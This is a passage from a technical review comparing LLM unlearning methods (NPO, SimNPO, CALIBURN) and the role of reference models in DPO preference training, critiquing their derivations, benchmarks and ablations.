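They gave two reasons for it. One comes from the work on SimPO: reference models tend to write worse text when they write at length, so long answers may be easier to unlearn. The other is a derivation of NPO's speed. If the average log-probability changes linearly with the model's weights, then after training for a time t it has fallen by roughly

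$$\frac{1}{\beta |y|}\log\left(1+2\beta |y|^2 t\right)$$

They concluded from this that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones. The formula supports this only at the beginning. For the two answers in the table, the long one is ahead until each token has lost about 0.4 nats of log-probability, and then the short one overtakes it. Halving the average token probability takes about ten times as long for the long answer as for the short one. Their conclusion relies on an approximation that holds only when β times the answer length is small, and here it is 10.

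The derivation also sets the reference model's probability to 1 for every answer. The reference model therefore plays no part in the result, and any effect of length must come from summing log-probabilities over tokens. The same argument applied to SimNPO gives a speed that does not depend on length.

### Results on the benchmarks

On the 5% TOFU task with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.99 and NPO 0.79, averaged over five runs. Utility was 0.58 for SimNPO and 0.57 for NPO, compared with 0.62 for the starting model. Both methods pass the test comfortably, so the 10% task is a better comparison. There, forget quality was 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO, and utility was 0.62 and 0.55, so SimNPO kept all of the starting model's utility. In sample answers, the NPO model sometimes repeated itself or inserted stray German words such as "Hinweis". SimNPO's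 answers looked more like the retrained model's, although the SimNPO and NPO models both answered one question by repeating the word "running".

When tuning the two methods, Fan and colleagues searched multipliers for the retain term between 0.5 and 1.5 for NPO and between 0.05 and 0.25 for SimNPO. Although SimNPO's multipliers were smaller, it also divides the forget term by the answer's length. For a 40-token answer at the start of training, the retain term therefore had between 1.3 and 20 times as much influence relative to the forget term under SimNPO as under NPO, depending on which multipliers were chosen. Zhang and colleagues had already found that a stronger retain term can improve both forget quality and utility, so some of SimNPO's advantage may come from its stronger retain term.

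The results on the MUSE news articles were as follows.

| Model | Verbatim recall, forget set | Knowledge, forget set | Privacy leakage (near 0 is best) | Knowledge, retain set (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 20.8 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 53.8 |
| NPO | 2.5 | 56.9 | 108.9 | 37.6 |
| SimNPO | 2.3 | 44.8 | 72.9 | 39.7 |

SimNPO comes closer than NPO to the retrained model on three of the four measures, but both methods suppress verbatim recall far below the retrained model's level, leave more knowledge of the forget set than that model has, and fail the privacy test by a wide margin. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO scores 48.3 on knowledge of the retain set, against NPO's 23.7. However, it scores 0 on knowledge of the forget set, far below the retrained model, and its privacy leakage of −19.8 is outside the passing range. The comparison on MUSE gives SimNPO an advantage,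 because Fan and colleagues tuned SimNPO's settings but ran NPO with those from the original benchmark.

On the biology part of WMDP, the SimNPO paper used the same search ranges for SimNPO and NPO. Both methods reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 65% to 26%, almost the level of guessing. MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 48% under SimNPO and to 44% under NPO. The paper acknowledges that both methods still unlearn by moving away from the starting model and lose utility as a result.

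The SimNPO paper also tests relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models for up to three epochs on a fifth of TOFU's 5% forget set, either chosen at random or made up of the examples with the shortest answers. In both cases, SimNPO's forget quality stayed higher than NPO's and declined more slowly. NPO's forget quality declined faster after training on the shortest answers than on the random examples.

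### Two changes at once

SimNPO drops NPO's reference model and also normalises for length. Fan and colleagues did not run the two other methods needed to test each change separately: one that normalises for length but keeps the reference model, and one that drops the reference model without normalising for length.

Their ablation reduces β to 0 in both methods. NPO then becomes plain gradient ascent, and SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's step divided by its length. With retain training added to both, the length-weighted version had much better forget quality. This is good evidence that normalising for length helps, but it doesn't test the effect of removing the reference, which has no influence on NPO's gradient when β is 0. Fan and colleagues write that this result explains why SimNPO has better forget quality than NPO, which would make length the main cause, rather than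 the reference.

Two other experiments give more evidence about the reference model. In the first, the researchers split the 5% TOFU forget set into two similar halves and fine-tuned a starting model on the retain set and the first half only. They then applied each unlearning method to both halves, so the model had not been trained on half of the answers it was supposed to forget.

| Model | Utility | Forget quality, half the model had learned | Forget quality, half it had not |
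|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

NPO failed completely on the half of the answers that the model had seen in training. The two halves should have answers of similar length, so length normalisation does not easily explain the gap between them. The weights could explain it, because NPO starts with a weight of 1 on the unseen answers and SimNPO starts with almost none. However, the starting model's low score on the unseen half is odd. The model may have learned something about those authors from the seen half, in which case the unseen half was not entirely new to it.

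In the second experiment, Fan and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on artificial sequences from three Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The retain chain moved mostly among states 1 to 3, one forget chain among states 4 to 6, and the other among states 7 to 9. They measured forgetting as the KL divergence between the model's predictions and a forget chain's true transition probabilities, and damage as the same divergence for the retain chain.

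When one forget chain had sequences of 20 states and the other had sequences of 5, NPO did more damage than SimNPO to reach the same amount of forgetting on the short sequences. In another run, every sequence had 20 states, but the model had never trained on the second forget chain. NPO again treated the two chains more unequally than SimNPO did.

The run with equal-length sequences comes closest to isolating the effect of the reference model. Every sequence has 20 states, so dividing by length only rescales the loss and β and can't shift unlearning effort between sequences. The two methods still differed in how sharply their weights fell, because SimNPO's β of 4, divided by 20, is equivalent to 0.2 for a whole sequence, while NPO's β was 1.0. Fan and colleagues chose each value for the best trade-off between forgetting and damage, which makes the comparison reasonably fair.

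These two experiments support the claim that the starting model is a poor reference when it knows some forget examples much better than others. On the standard TOFU task, the starting model has memorised nearly all the answers, so the reference causes much less unevenness. Length and the stronger retain term are more likely explanations for SimNPO's advantage there.

### The drift objection

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Unlearning That Lasts*. They write that SimNPO's forget loss has no term to control how far the model moves from its starting point, so the model often drifts and loses utility even with retain training. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, likewise describe NPO's probability ratio as an implicit anchor that prevents drift.

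Singh and colleagues built a dataset called Less Prominent Facts (LPF), with 100 forget questions and 500 retain questions about five historical topics such as the Salem witch trials and the Cod Wars. The models had learned these facts in ordinary pre-training. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the model answered all 15 paraphrases of the question incorrectly, with and without other questions and answers in the prompt. They also used a judge model to compare each unlearned model's replies to general requests with the starting model's. A win rate of 0.5 means the replies were equally good.

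They repeated the comparison on RWKU, a benchmark whose forget set consists of passages about famous people. These are the results for both datasets, with RWKU scores from its question-answering part.

| Set-up and method | Forget accuracy, % (lower is better) | Retain accuracy, % (higher is better) | Win rate (near 0.5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPF, Llama 3.2 3B: starting model | 76 | 60 | 0.50 |
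| LPF, Llama 3.2 3B: NPO | 6 | 45 | 0.27 |
| LPF, Llama 3.2 3B: SimNPO | 32 | 50 | 0.10 |
| LPF, Phi-3 Mini: starting model | 82 | 77 | 0.50 |
| LPF, Phi-3 Mini: NPO | 1 | 69 | 0.31 |
| LPF, Phi-3 Mini: SimNPO | 45 | 69 | 0.06 |
| RWKU, Phi-3 Mini: starting model | 79 | 61 | 0.50 |
| RWKU, Phi-3 Mini: NPO | 50 | 38 | 0.48 |
| RWKU, Phi-3 Mini: SimNPO | 43 | 46 | 0.47 |

On LPF, SimNPO forgot less than NPO and did more damage to the model's general replies, which became very repetitive. The damage did not show up in MMLU scores on the Llama model, which were 57.7 for SimNPO and 57.6 for NPO. SimNPO's win rate stayed between 0.06 and 0.12 when the weight of its retain term was changed between 0.5 and 1.1. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, its win rate was 0.05. On RWKU, SimNPO forgot slightly more than NPO, retained more, and had almost the same win rate.

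The damage on LPF is real, but the missing reference is a doubtful explanation for it. NPO's reference only makes the updates shrink, and SimNPO's updates shrink too. On TOFU, Fan and colleagues found that each model's KL divergence from the starting model grew at a similar, roughly logarithmic rate under both methods.

The LPF runs give further reason for doubt. Singh and colleagues trained SimNPO with a learning rate of 0.00002, about twice the 0.000009 they used for NPO. When they trained for 60 epochs on the original questions instead of 10 epochs with paraphrases, both methods had a win rate of 0.12, but NPO's retain accuracy fell to 14%, despite the reference in its forget loss, while SimNPO's was 45%.

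A direct test would add an anchor to SimNPO and see whether the damage disappears. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) uses such combinations for another purpose. It pairs SimNPO's forget loss with a retain loss that penalises either the KL divergence or the squared difference between the current and starting models' log-probabilities on retain data. A method can therefore remove the reference model from the forget loss and still use it as an anchor to limit changes to the rest of the model's behaviour.

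### Independent comparisons

*OpenUnlearning* (2025), a benchmarking framework by Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, compares eight methods on TOFU, with 27 tuning trials for each. Its overall score is the harmonic mean of scores for memorisation, privacy and utility. A higher memorisation score means less memorisation.

| Model | Overall | Utility | Privacy | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.58 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
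| SimNPO | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.52 |

SimNPO ranked first of the eight and NPO joint fourth. Neither lost any noticeable utility, so these runs show no sign of the drift that Singh and colleagues describe. Almost the whole gap between them comes from privacy. NPO pushed memorisation well below the retrained model's level, which makes its unusually low probabilities on the forget set easy to detect. SimNPO stopped almost exactly at that level, which fits the way its weight fades at a fixed average probability.

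The tuning procedure may have contributed to NPO's low score. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by memorisation and utility alone, because the privacy tests require a retrained model, which real users don't have. This rewards a method for forgetting as much as it can without losing utility, even if it ends up showing less memorisation than the retrained model. They warn that choosing settings or combining scores differently can change the ranking considerably.

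NPO can do much better under similar scoring. Choi and colleagues ran it on the 10% TOFU task with a standard optimiser and got overall scores of 0.69 for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and 0.72 for the 3-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.72 and 0.74 for the retrained models. On the 5% task, NPO scored only 0.54 and 0.61 with the same optimiser, again mainly because of privacy. Choi and colleagues calculated the scores somewhat differently from *OpenUnlearning*, so the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable, but NPO's result clearly depends heavily on the set-up.

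Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, compared SimNPO and NPO on claims from published papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims and unlearned only one set. When they updated all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, with retain training, SimNPO cut the share of exactly correct answers on the unlearned set from 94% to 65%, and NPO cut it to 75%. SimNPO also kept more knowledge from related papers, with 89% of answers correct against 83% for NPO. When they used LoRA on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, NPO cut accuracy on the unlearned set more than SimNPO did, to 70% against 82%.

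Both methods used β = 0.3 in these experiments, which is a normal value for NPO but very low for SimNPO. At that setting, SimNPO's second factor is still 0.72 when the average token probability has fallen to 0.15, so the method is close to gradient ascent with a correction for length. We can therefore learn little from these experiments about how SimNPO slows down.

Paul and colleagues also ran both methods on OLMo with LoRA and, by their description, no retain training. MMLU accuracy fell from 59% to 39% under NPO and 44% under SimNPO after unlearning the first set, and to 28% under NPO and 38% under SimNPO after the second. NPO lost more accuracy even though it uses a reference model, but SimNPO may have benefited from retain training, because their list of settings for these runs gives it a retain weight of 4 and NPO a retain weight of 0.

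Neither method removed the claims themselves. OLMo was trained to unlearn the first set of questions by updating all its weights, with retain training included. Afterward, it still answered about 90% of the second set correctly under NPO and 89% under SimNPO, the same as before unlearning.

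## CALIBURN: replacing the reference with the model's own confidence

SimNPO in effect compares every answer with the constant 1. CALIBURN, published in 2026, compares each token with one minus the probability that the current model gives that token, so the comparison changes during training. It first appeared as CATNIP in a 2025 NeurIPS workshop abstract, *LLM Unlearning via Calibrated and Tokenized Negative Preference Alignment*, which describes methods like NPO as confined by their choice of reference model. The 2026 version goes further and claims that the quality of the reference limits how well alignment-based unlearning (unlearning with losses borrowed from preference training) can work.

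### Two complaints about a fixed reference

One complaint is that a fixed reference leads to indiscriminate updates. Fan and colleagues said much the same when they proposed SimNPO, and the NPO formula supports them, since every answer starts with a weight of 1 no matter how well the model knows it.

"Quality" is an odd word for this problem, though, because the frozen copy matches the starting model exactly. NPO divides the model's probabilities by the copy's, which at the first step cancels all the information about how well the model knows each answer. Like SimNPO's criticism, this one doesn't apply to a reference trained only on retain data.

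CALIBURN's developers also say that these methods do worse in realistic conditions, where forget data may be scarce and texts vary in length. Length does affect NPO, because the weight depends on the total log-probability that a text has lost. Suppose every token's probability has dropped by 5%. With β = 0.05, as in CALIBURN's NPO experiments, the weight is 0.96 for a 30-token answer, 0.42 for a 512-token passage and 0.01 for a 2,048-token passage. NPO therefore almost stops training the model to forget the longest passages before it has forgotten much of them.

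The reference doesn't cause this problem, and dividing by length or weighting each token separately could fix it without removing the reference. The formula also doesn't explain why NPO should struggle with a small set of short answers, where NPO's weight stays high.

### From two models to one

DPO starts from a comparison between two answers to the same prompt. CALIBURN's derivation keeps one answer and compares two models instead. Imagine that a text came from one of two models, each equally likely beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it came from the first are the probability the first gives it divided by the probability the second gives it. Raising both probabilities to the power β makes the comparison sharper or softer, and the "preference" for the current model over a second model q becomes

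$$P(\pi_\theta\succ q\mid x,y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^\beta+q(y\mid x)^\beta}$$

On a forget answer, the current model should lose this comparison, so the loss is −log(1 − P). If q is the starting model, the loss equals log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β), which is the NPO loss of Zhang and colleagues without its constant factor of 2/β. CALIBURN differs from NPO in its choice of q and in making the comparison at every token.

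Write p for the probability that the current model gives a forget token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. CALIBURN sets q to 1 − p̂, where the hat means that training treats the number as a constant and computes no gradient through it. The loss averages over the tokens of each answer:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\text{forget set}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_i}{1-\hat p_i}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

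The fraction is the odds of the token. We can only loosely call 1 − p a second model, because its values don't form a probability distribution. For Karachi, Lima and Oslo they are 0.335, 0.755 and 0.910, which add up to 2. But the loss only uses the value for the forget token, so this causes no problems in practice.

Differentiating the loss, and rescaling it by 2/β to match NPO, gives a gradient-ascent step multiplied by

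$$W=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+(1-p)^{\beta}}$$

If p̂ were not held constant, the gradient through it would also divide the weight by 1 − p, making the weight 100 times larger for a token with a probability of 0.99.

### What the weights favour

At β = 2, the setting used for CALIBURN on WMDP, a token with a probability of 0.9 has a weight of 1.98 and one with a probability of 0.1 has a weight of 0.02. Under a fixed reference, both start at 1. CALIBURN therefore addresses the first complaint from the first step.

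However, CALIBURN has a fixed point of its own, since its weight equals 1 at a probability of one half for every token and every β. A very large β turns the weight into a switch that is on above one half and off below. This threshold doesn't depend on what a retrained model would predict. If a token is easy to guess from grammar alone, and a model that had never seen the forget set would give it a probability of 0.8, CALIBURN still pushes it down with a weight of 1.88.

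Two earlier methods also weight each token by the current model's probability and use no reference. One is WGA, whose weight is p^α. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, proposed the other, SatImp, whose weight is

$$W_{SatImp}=p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}$$

The first factor represents "saturation", the idea that training should concentrate on tokens the model has not yet forgotten. The second represents "importance", the idea that some tokens carry the meaning of a sentence and deserve more emphasis. With β₁ = 5 and β₂ = 1, the values used on TOFU, the weight peaks at a probability of about 0.83 and then falls for tokens the model is nearly certain of.

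| Token's probability | CALIBURN, β = 5 | WGA, α = 5 | SatImp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 0.010 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.059 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The overall size of the numbers in a column matters little because the optimiser cancels most of it. The methods differ in how the weight varies with the model's confidence. A token at 0.5 gets half the weight of one at 0.9 under CALIBURN, but only a nineteenth under WGA, so CALIBURN continues to act on facts that the model partly retains.

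CALIBURN points out that its weight changes fastest at a probability of 0.5, and concludes that the model moves quickly through the range where it is uncertain. The conclusion is roughly right, but the argument for it is flawed, because how fast the weight changes is different from how hard it pushes on a token's logit. For a token with probability p, that push is the weight times 1 − p, which at β = 2 is 0.20 when p is 0.9, 0.50 when p is 0.5 and 0.02 when p is 0.1.

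Yang and colleagues labelled every token in TOFU by hand as important or not, with four people reviewing each example, and found that the important tokens tended to have low probability. In a sentence about where someone studied, for example, the university's name is harder to predict than the words around it. This is awkward for any method that follows the model's confidence, because it gives such tokens the least weight. Yet when they compared the two principles directly, saturation did better overall than importance. Multiplying the two weights helped the model keep more of the retain text, but on Llama 2 it forgot slightly less than with saturation alone.

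### Results without retain data

CALIBURN's main experiments use only forget data. The WMDP experiments used Zephyr 7B and unlearned biology and cybersecurity separately, with 1,000 documents for each subject and every document cut to its first 512 tokens. They computed the loss on every sixteenth token.

They measured forgetting against RMU, a method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of hazardous text while a second loss protects its representation of retain text. To pass, a method had to achieve at least 80% of RMU's reduction in accuracy, which meant scoring about 38 or less on biology and 30 or less on cybersecurity. It also had to lose no more than 15% of the original MMLU score, which meant scoring at least 49.4.

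| Model | Biology, % (lower is better) | MMLU after biology, % | Cybersecurity, % (lower is better) | MMLU after cybersecurity, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 63.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| RMU, with retain data | 31.9 | 57.2 | 26.9 | 57.8 |
| NPO | 62.7 | 56.9 | 36.9 | 55.3 |
| SimNPO | 27.1 | 47.4 | 34.2 | 54.3 |
| CALIBURN | 28.4 | 51.4 | 28.7 | 53.0 |

CALIBURN is the only method trained on forget data alone that passes both tests on both subjects. SimNPO forgets slightly more biology, but it misses the MMLU limit by two points and forgets too little cybersecurity. RMU keeps far more general knowledge than any of these methods because it also trains on retain data. Without that data, its MMLU score fell to 25.5, about what guessing gives.

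NPO's biology result looks wrong, or at least badly tuned, because accuracy fell by only one point. Fan and colleagues had got it down to 26%, though with an MMLU score of 44%, and Yang and colleagues had got it down to 52.6%. SimNPO's figures almost match those that Fan and colleagues reported. On cybersecurity, NPO's accuracy fell from 40.1% after one epoch to 36.9% after three, and was still falling when training stopped. The table is therefore good evidence that CALIBURN improves a little on SimNPO, but it doesn't reliably show how much CALIBURN improves on NPO.

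SatImp's results show that weighting tokens by confidence doesn't protect a model by itself. When SatImp was applied to WMDP without retain data, accuracy fell to about 25% on both subjects, but MMLU also fell, from 58.5% to 32.0%. WGA did slightly worse, with MMLU at 29.6%. The comparison with CALIBURN is inexact because the settings differ, and Yang and colleagues give one MMLU figure for the two subjects together, so their models may have had more to unlearn at once. Still, MMLU dropped by about 27 points with SatImp and only 5 to 7 with CALIBURN, which suggests that the shape of the weight, or how carefully the stopping point is chosen, makes a large difference.

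The CALIBURN experiments on the Harry Potter books used the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and trained on the full text in pieces of 2,048 tokens. They added 400 questions to the 100 in MUSE and scored each answer by how many words it shared with the correct one. This time the standard for forgetting was gradient ascent, and passing required a memory score of about 8 or less and an MMLU score of at least 51.4.

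| Model | Memory of Harry Potter (lower is better) | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.0 | 60.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 |
| SimNPO | 6.9 | 51.8 |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2 |

Both SimNPO and CALIBURN pass, with nearly the same loss of general knowledge. CALIBURN's result hardly depends on β, with memory scores of 3.9, 2.5 and 2.3 at β values of 2, 4 and 6. NPO's failure is consistent with the arithmetic for long passages, where its weight collapses after a very small drop per token.

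However, a score near zero is a doubtful goal, because the retrained model in MUSE scores well above zero on this kind of question. CALIBURN's sample answers show why its score is so low. The model output "Answer: None" when asked about the core of Harry's wand or the name of Ron's pet rat, and its response to another question was that there were no questions to answer. Like a refusal, such responses may be enough to suppress the books, but an outsider could easily tell the model from one that was never trained on them.

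CALIBURN's developers acknowledge that the method also suppresses legitimate knowledge. Without retain data, it lowered MMLU scores by 5 to 8 points in these runs. Adding a KL penalty on retain data prevents most of that loss. On Llama 3.2, CALIBURN with the penalty had a memory score of zero and an MMLU score of 59.5%, even when the prompt told the model to play a literary scholar and answer directly. NPO with the same penalty had a memory score of 39.7 under that prompt, about the same as the starting model, but the prompt had little forgetting to undo because NPO had already scored 33.6 under the ordinary prompt.

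The largest model tested with CALIBURN was the 12-billion-parameter Mistral NeMo, trained with LoRA. On this model too, CALIBURN with a KL penalty reached a memory score of zero, while scores on three general benchmarks changed by less than 1.5 points. Results on models of 3 to 12 billion parameters may not carry over to much larger ones.

Dropping the frozen model also saved about 5 gigabytes of memory on each of two GPUs, or 12% of peak memory use. NPO could save a similar amount by storing the reference's log-probabilities before training.

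### What the ablation tests

The experiment most relevant to the reference used a much smaller forget set, 132 questions and answers about Harry Potter, each about 30 tokens long. It compared the full CALIBURN method with two altered versions. One restored the starting model as a fixed reference but still compared token by token. The other kept the model's own confidence as the reference but compared whole answers, with the log-ratio divided by length.

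| Version | Memory of Harry Potter (lower is better) | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.99 | 60.45 |
| Full method | 0.74 | 59.10 |
| Fixed reference, token by token | 21.16 | 60.23 |
| Own confidence, whole answers | 35.04 | 60.29 |

Both changes made the method worse, so both parts contribute. Restoring the fixed reference reduced forgetting by 20 points, and comparing whole answers instead of tokens reduced it by 34. The method still removed nearly half of the memory score with a fixed reference, but only an eighth with whole answers. If the reference were the main obstacle, one would expect restoring it to reduce forgetting more than giving up the token-level comparison did.

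The formulas make the result easier to interpret, because each of the three versions is nearly the same as an earlier method. The full method uses β = 1 on this dataset. The denominator of CALIBURN's weight is then p + (1 − p) = 1, so the substitute reference cancels out and the weight becomes 2p. This is WGA with α = 1, apart from the constant and the averaging over tokens.

The version with a fixed reference is the token-wise NPO that Wang and colleagues proposed, again with an average over tokens. If it also used β = 1, the full method's weight is p + r times as large, where p is the token's current probability and r is its starting probability. For a token that starts at 0.9, this factor falls from 1.8 to 0.9 over the course of unlearning, so the two versions treat it similarly. For a token that starts at 0.1, the factor falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The full method therefore differs mainly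 in leaving alone tokens the model hardly knew, which was the point of the first complaint. It is surprising that this makes a difference of 20 points.

Part of the gap in forgetting may arise because training changed the two versions by different amounts. The fixed-reference version forgot less, but it also lost only 0.2 points on MMLU, compared with 1.4 for the full method. With more training, it might have forgotten more by the time its MMLU loss reached 1.4 points. A fair comparison would train both versions until their MMLU scores had dropped equally.

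The whole-answer version has a different problem, because moving from tokens to whole answers also removes the confidence signal from the reference. CALIBURN's printed formula mixes token and answer symbols, but the paper's description implies that it compares the probability of the entire answer with one minus that probability. A 30-token answer whose tokens average a probability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.04, so its complement is 0.96. Dividing the log-ratio by length brings the effective reference even closer to 1, the value SimNPO uses. The 34-point loss therefore reflects both the move to whole answers and the removal of the confidence signal. A fourth version, with whole answers and a fixed reference, would have helped to separate their effects.

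Other work supports the idea that finer weighting matters in itself. Yang and colleagues applied a weight of the same form as WGA's, without a reference, to single tokens, groups of tokens, whole answers and whole batches. As they made the weighting sharper, the versions for whole answers and batches forgot markedly less, and the finer versions balanced forgetting and retention better. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes NPO as gradient ascent with a weight for each whole answer and cites this result in favour of WGA, but does not test it further.

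None of this tests the claim about reference quality. Wherever CALIBURN's experiments used a fixed reference, it was the starting model. The appendix varies β, the base model and the prompt, but no experiment runs the same loss with a better and a worse reference, such as one trained only on retain data and one that had seen part of the forget set. The ablation shows that, with token-level weighting, the model's current confidence was a more useful guide than its starting confidence on 132 short answers, but it does not show how much a better reference model would have helped.

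## Does a better reference help? Experiments from ordinary preference training

Researchers who use DPO for its original purpose, training on human preferences, have changed the reference model while keeping the loss the same. CALIBURN does not include this kind of experiment.

Most of these experiments report scores on AlpacaEval 2, a set of about 800 instructions. GPT-4 compares the trained model's answer to each instruction with its own. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model wins, corrected for GPT-4's preference for long answers. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) reports standard deviations of about 0.8 points for its scores, so a one-point difference means little.

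### How closely to follow the reference

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) trained two 7-billion-parameter models on about 64,000 pairs of answers. One model was built on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, on Llama 2. The first experiment used the usual frozen copy of the initial model as the reference and varied only β. A large β keeps the model close to the reference, because even a small improvement over the reference then shrinks the gradient weight.

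| β | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | output broke down |

The best β was five to ten times smaller than the 0.1 used in earlier DPO training of both models. Performance dropped quickly when β was just below its best value.

Liu and colleagues found a reason for each effect. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the better of two held-out answers the higher probability 43.5% of the time. Training with β = 0.1 raised this to 49.5%, while β = 0.01 raised it to 60.5%. A model that stays close to its reference therefore keeps many of the reference's wrong rankings. But a small β also let the probabilities of a few tokens change enormously, especially that of the token that ends an answer, and answers grew longer. DPO compares whole answers, so it does little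 to prevent extreme changes to single tokens.

### Tuned DPO against training without a reference

Next, Liu and colleagues removed the reference from the DPO loss and tuned β again. Without it, the best score was 12.84, compared with 16.25 for DPO, and answers averaged 745 tokens instead of 359. The reference therefore helped in ordinary preference training, but Fan and colleagues did not run this test for unlearning.

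When tuned to β = 0.01, DPO also outscored ORPO, a method that has no reference model and adds ordinary training on the preferred answers. ORPO's score of 14.7 had beaten the 13.42 of Zephyr, a Mistral model trained by DPO with β = 0.1. However, Liu and colleagues took ORPO's score from a public leaderboard, so only DPO got the extra tuning. They also didn't run SimPO, from which SimNPO takes its length normalisation.

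SimPO is harder to beat. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tuned SimPO and DPO over a small grid and found SimPO ahead by 3 to 6 points on all four models. In *Pre-DPO*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched more widely and found SimPO clearly ahead on two models that had only had basic instruction training, but DPO narrowly ahead on two finished chat models.

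Pan and colleagues suggest that length explains the split. In the preference data for the first two models, the shorter answer in each pair was on average 47% shorter than the longer one. In the data for the chat models, the differences were 30% and 22%, so length normalisation had less to correct. If they are right, some of SimPO's advantage comes from how it handles length, not from dropping the reference, as seems true of SimNPO on TOFU.

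### A stronger model as the reference

Liu and colleagues then used two more capable models as references. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.55 on AlpacaEval 2 by itself, and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.40. The table gives the best result over all values of β.

| Reference | Mistral | Tulu 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The initial model itself | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 20.25 | 7.85 |
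| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 15.37 | 11.17 |

The strongest reference made the Mistral model slightly worse, while a weaker one from the same family raised its score by 4 points. With the Mistral reference, Tulu 2 scored lower than it had before preference training, and its output broke down whenever β was 0.1 or less. Liu and colleagues concluded that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model being trained, perhaps in its architecture or original training data.

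The evidence for this is weak. It comes from only four combinations, without any measure of similarity, and Tulu 2's gain of 0.7 points from the Llama reference is too small to add much support. Llama 2 and Llama 3 also tokenize text differently, so whatever similarity matters does not require a shared vocabulary.

In both combinations that improved the score, the best β was 1.0, 50 to 100 times the best value with the initial model as reference. At β = 1, DPO's gradient weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 once the model's log-probability margin for the better answer exceeds the reference's by 2 nats. At β = 0.01, the same fall takes 200 nats. A good reference at a high β therefore acts almost as a target for that margin, and the Mistral model finished just below its reference's score.

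### Pre-DPO: training twice

A strong and similar reference can come from training the same initial model with DPO. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues made their best DPO-trained Mistral model the reference and trained the initial model again. The score rose only at β = 1.0, from 16.24 to just 16.75.

Pan and colleagues turned this idea into a method, Pre-DPO. They first train the initial model with DPO or SimPO and freeze the result, which they call a guiding reference model. They then train a fresh copy of the initial model with DPO on the same data, using the frozen model as the reference.

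The guide changes the gradient weights from the first step. In standard DPO, the model being trained and its reference start out identical, so every pair has a weight of 0.5. With a guide, consider an example where β is 0.05 and the initial model assigns equal probability to both answers in each of two pairs. If the guide's log-probability is 40 nats higher for the better answer in one pair, that pair starts with a weight of 0.88. If it is still 20 nats higher for the worse answer in the other, that pair starts at 0.27. The second run therefore gives more weight to the pairs the first run learned.

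| Model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, basic instruction training | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, chat model | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, basic instruction training | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat model | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The average gain was 2.5 points. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, scores rose in seven of the eight comparisons and fell slightly in one, from 33.1 to 32.6. Extra training does not explain the gains, because standard DPO still scored lower when Pan and colleagues ran it for two epochs to match Pre-DPO's compute. The two Llama models scored 11.0 and 35.2 with standard DPO, against 12.5 and 39.3 with Pre-DPO.

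The Pre-DPO paper also split the preference data in half and trained one guide on each half. On the first half, the guide trained on that half did better: standard DPO scored 11.6, Pre-DPO with the other half's guide scored 12.9, and Pre-DPO with the matching guide scored 13.9. On the second half, the three scores were between 13.8 and 14.1, too close to separate.

### References that change during training

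Gorbatovski and colleagues update the reference during training. In a hard update, they replace it with a copy of the current model after a fixed number of steps, and repeat this throughout training. In a soft update, they blend some of the current model's weights into it at every step.

Their reason is that DPO often lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, and the lost probability goes to text outside the training data. By the time this happens, the gradient weight may be too small for training to reverse it. A hard update makes the reference identical to the model being trained again, which returns the weight to 0.5.

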